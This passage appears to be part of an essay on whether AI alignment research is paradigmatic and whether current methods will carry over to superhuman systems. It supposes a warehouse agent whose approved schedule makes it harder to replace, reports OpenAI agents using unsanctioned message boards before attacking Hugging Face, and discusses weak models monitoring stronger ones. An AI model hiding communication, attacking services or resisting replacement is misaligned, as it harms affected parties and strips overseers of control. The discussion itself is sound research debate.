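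1. Researchers could build the paradigm around a basic concept, such as agency, in the hope that understanding it would make alignment easy. But the first paradigm in a field is seldom suited to the questions that later turn out to matter, and replacing it can take decades. Powerful AI may not wait that long.
2. They could fix what "AI" and "well-behaved" mean and make everyone work on the resulting problem. But nobody knew enough to choose the definitions, and the choice would discourage people from improving them.

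The writer preferred to divide research into three parts: defining the terms, working out what the definitions imply, and solving the problem they pose. Several paradigms could then exist side by side. One reader replied that this scheme was itself an attempt to give alignment a paradigm, and the writer largely agreed. Another doubted that anyone was pushing for a single paradigm soon, and the writer admitted having heard this view only in private conversations.

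Language models have weakened the first argument, because they gave researchers a common object of study without anyone choosing it, and much of the field began studying them within a few years. But this work has strengthened the second argument by drawing attention away from the question of what an agent is, as the writer feared.

In a later dialogue on LessWrong, a member of the team that runs the site gave up the goal of making alignment paradigmatic. He or she said the field should instead aim to be able to form a paradigm, notice when it fails and form a new one. A colleague wondered whether forming the first paradigm would lead to the rest anyway, and doubted that anyone could steer the process. The first speaker thought the important skill was agreeing on what counts as progress.

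Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, explains why that agreement is hard to trust. People can see whether a drug cures patients, but nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system, so alignment researchers have to rely on one another's predictions about what will help. The opinions of respected researchers count for more, and these researchers are respected because other respected researchers respect them. Ruby calls this "eigen-evaluation" and compares it to the way Google ranks a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it.

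Such a system can produce a consensus even if nobody discovers anything. Suppose two theorists and two experimenters each start with 25% of the influence and, in each round, pass it on to the people they respect. One theorist gives half to the other theorist and half to an experimenter. The other theorist gives everything to the first, and the experimenters respect only each other. The theorists' joint share drops from 50% to 37.5% after one round, 25% after two and 19% after three, and it keeps falling towards zero.

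A commenter objected that people can also agree because they have checked the reasoning. Everyone who multiplies 67 by 23 gets 1,541 without deferring to anyone. Ruby accepted the example but doubted that it applied to much of alignment research. Both may be right about different parts of the field, since a theorem about panels of reviewers is easier to check than a forecast of which agenda will prevent a disaster.

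Others hold that alignment is still pre-paradigmatic, for different reasons. Dovetail thinks the field at least has a broadly agreed cluster of problems, and much of its own work therefore consists of finding definitions. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short LessWrong post, reports a conversation in which a researcher named John said that alignment had no good paradigm and might be about three paradigms away from the right one. He valued work on natural abstractions mainly because it might lead to a better paradigm. The number was a guess, but if his view is right, a research programme of this kind should be replaced by something its own members consider better, and a judge could check whether that happens.

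A forum commenter thought alignment resembled chemistry before atomic theory much more than mathematics, and expected researchers to discard more than 80% of its output. Even if they do, that would be weak evidence that the field lacks a paradigm, because Cole found that scientists soon forget most new papers in physics too.

Some people see normal science in parts of alignment. One early classification listed interpretability and work on biased datasets as already having a paradigm, and agent foundations as lacking one. This is weak evidence about alignment, because most of that paradigm came from machine learning. The work of Anthropic's automated researchers is newer and stronger evidence, because they studied faults that alignment researchers had defined, using methods that grew out of alignment's own work on human feedback.

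People who disagree about the field's present state also disagree about how a paradigm would arrive. One view on LessWrong is that researchers in an unsettled field should spend a lot of time explaining their assumptions to one another. The opposing view is that schools don't reach a paradigm by talking until they compromise. Franklin's case favours the second view, because he won people over by explaining the Leyden jar, which they all owned.

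### Whether the results will carry over to smarter systems

Someone could accept that parts of alignment research have a paradigm and still doubt that it will work for aligning systems smarter than people. In early 2026 Jan Leike of Anthropic told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, also thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods work on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects a lot to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

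They worry because training from human feedback, benchmarks and model organisms all need somebody who can recognise a bad answer. Suppose the warehouse agent proposes a delivery schedule so complicated that no manager can follow it. The managers see costs fall and approve it, so training rewards whatever produced the schedule, even if part of the schedule makes the agent harder to replace. A thousand successes on schedules the managers could follow would not show what happens when they can't.

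The reply is that researchers will have many chances to learn. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative work. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, since models cost too much to build, improve too slowly during training, and have progressed too smoothly. He also thinks training on human writing has given models a fairly good grasp of human values, which leading researchers in 2019 doubted was possible.

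David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no more progress. He is hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones. Greenblatt partly supports him, saying that basic methods of this kind have worked better than he expected, though people have put less effort into them than he had hoped.

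Low estimates of risk aren't evidence of a paradigm. Dalrymple could be right because training on human text happens to produce well-behaved models, even if no two schools agree on why. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%, though he includes outcomes other than extinction.

The reply is strongest where people can see failures and fix them, since smooth progress helps much less if failures become invisible. OpenAI's agents were already using unsanctioned message boards weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, so either nobody noticed or noticing was not enough to prevent the attack. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple gave their views before this happened. But the attack did limited damage and taught outsiders a good deal, which is roughly how Garriga-Alonso expects things to go.

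Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light, but it was a paradigm for two centuries. Alignment methods that fail on superhuman systems could likewise support the normal science of a mature field on today's models. The comparison works less well for alignment as a whole, because engineers in 1800 did not need mechanics to work near the speed of light, whereas alignment researchers define their subject partly by systems that nobody can fully check.

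Researchers could partly test this disagreement by developing a method on one generation of models, applying it unchanged to the next, and publishing how much worse it did. Anthropic took a small step toward this by trying its automated researchers' methods on larger models, and researchers could repeat the experiments with weak supervisors in the same way. If the drop in performance shrank from one generation to the next, Garriga-Alonso's case would be stronger. If it grew as models approached and passed the ability of their checkers, Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt would have been right to worry, and researchers would find out while they still had known answers to check against.
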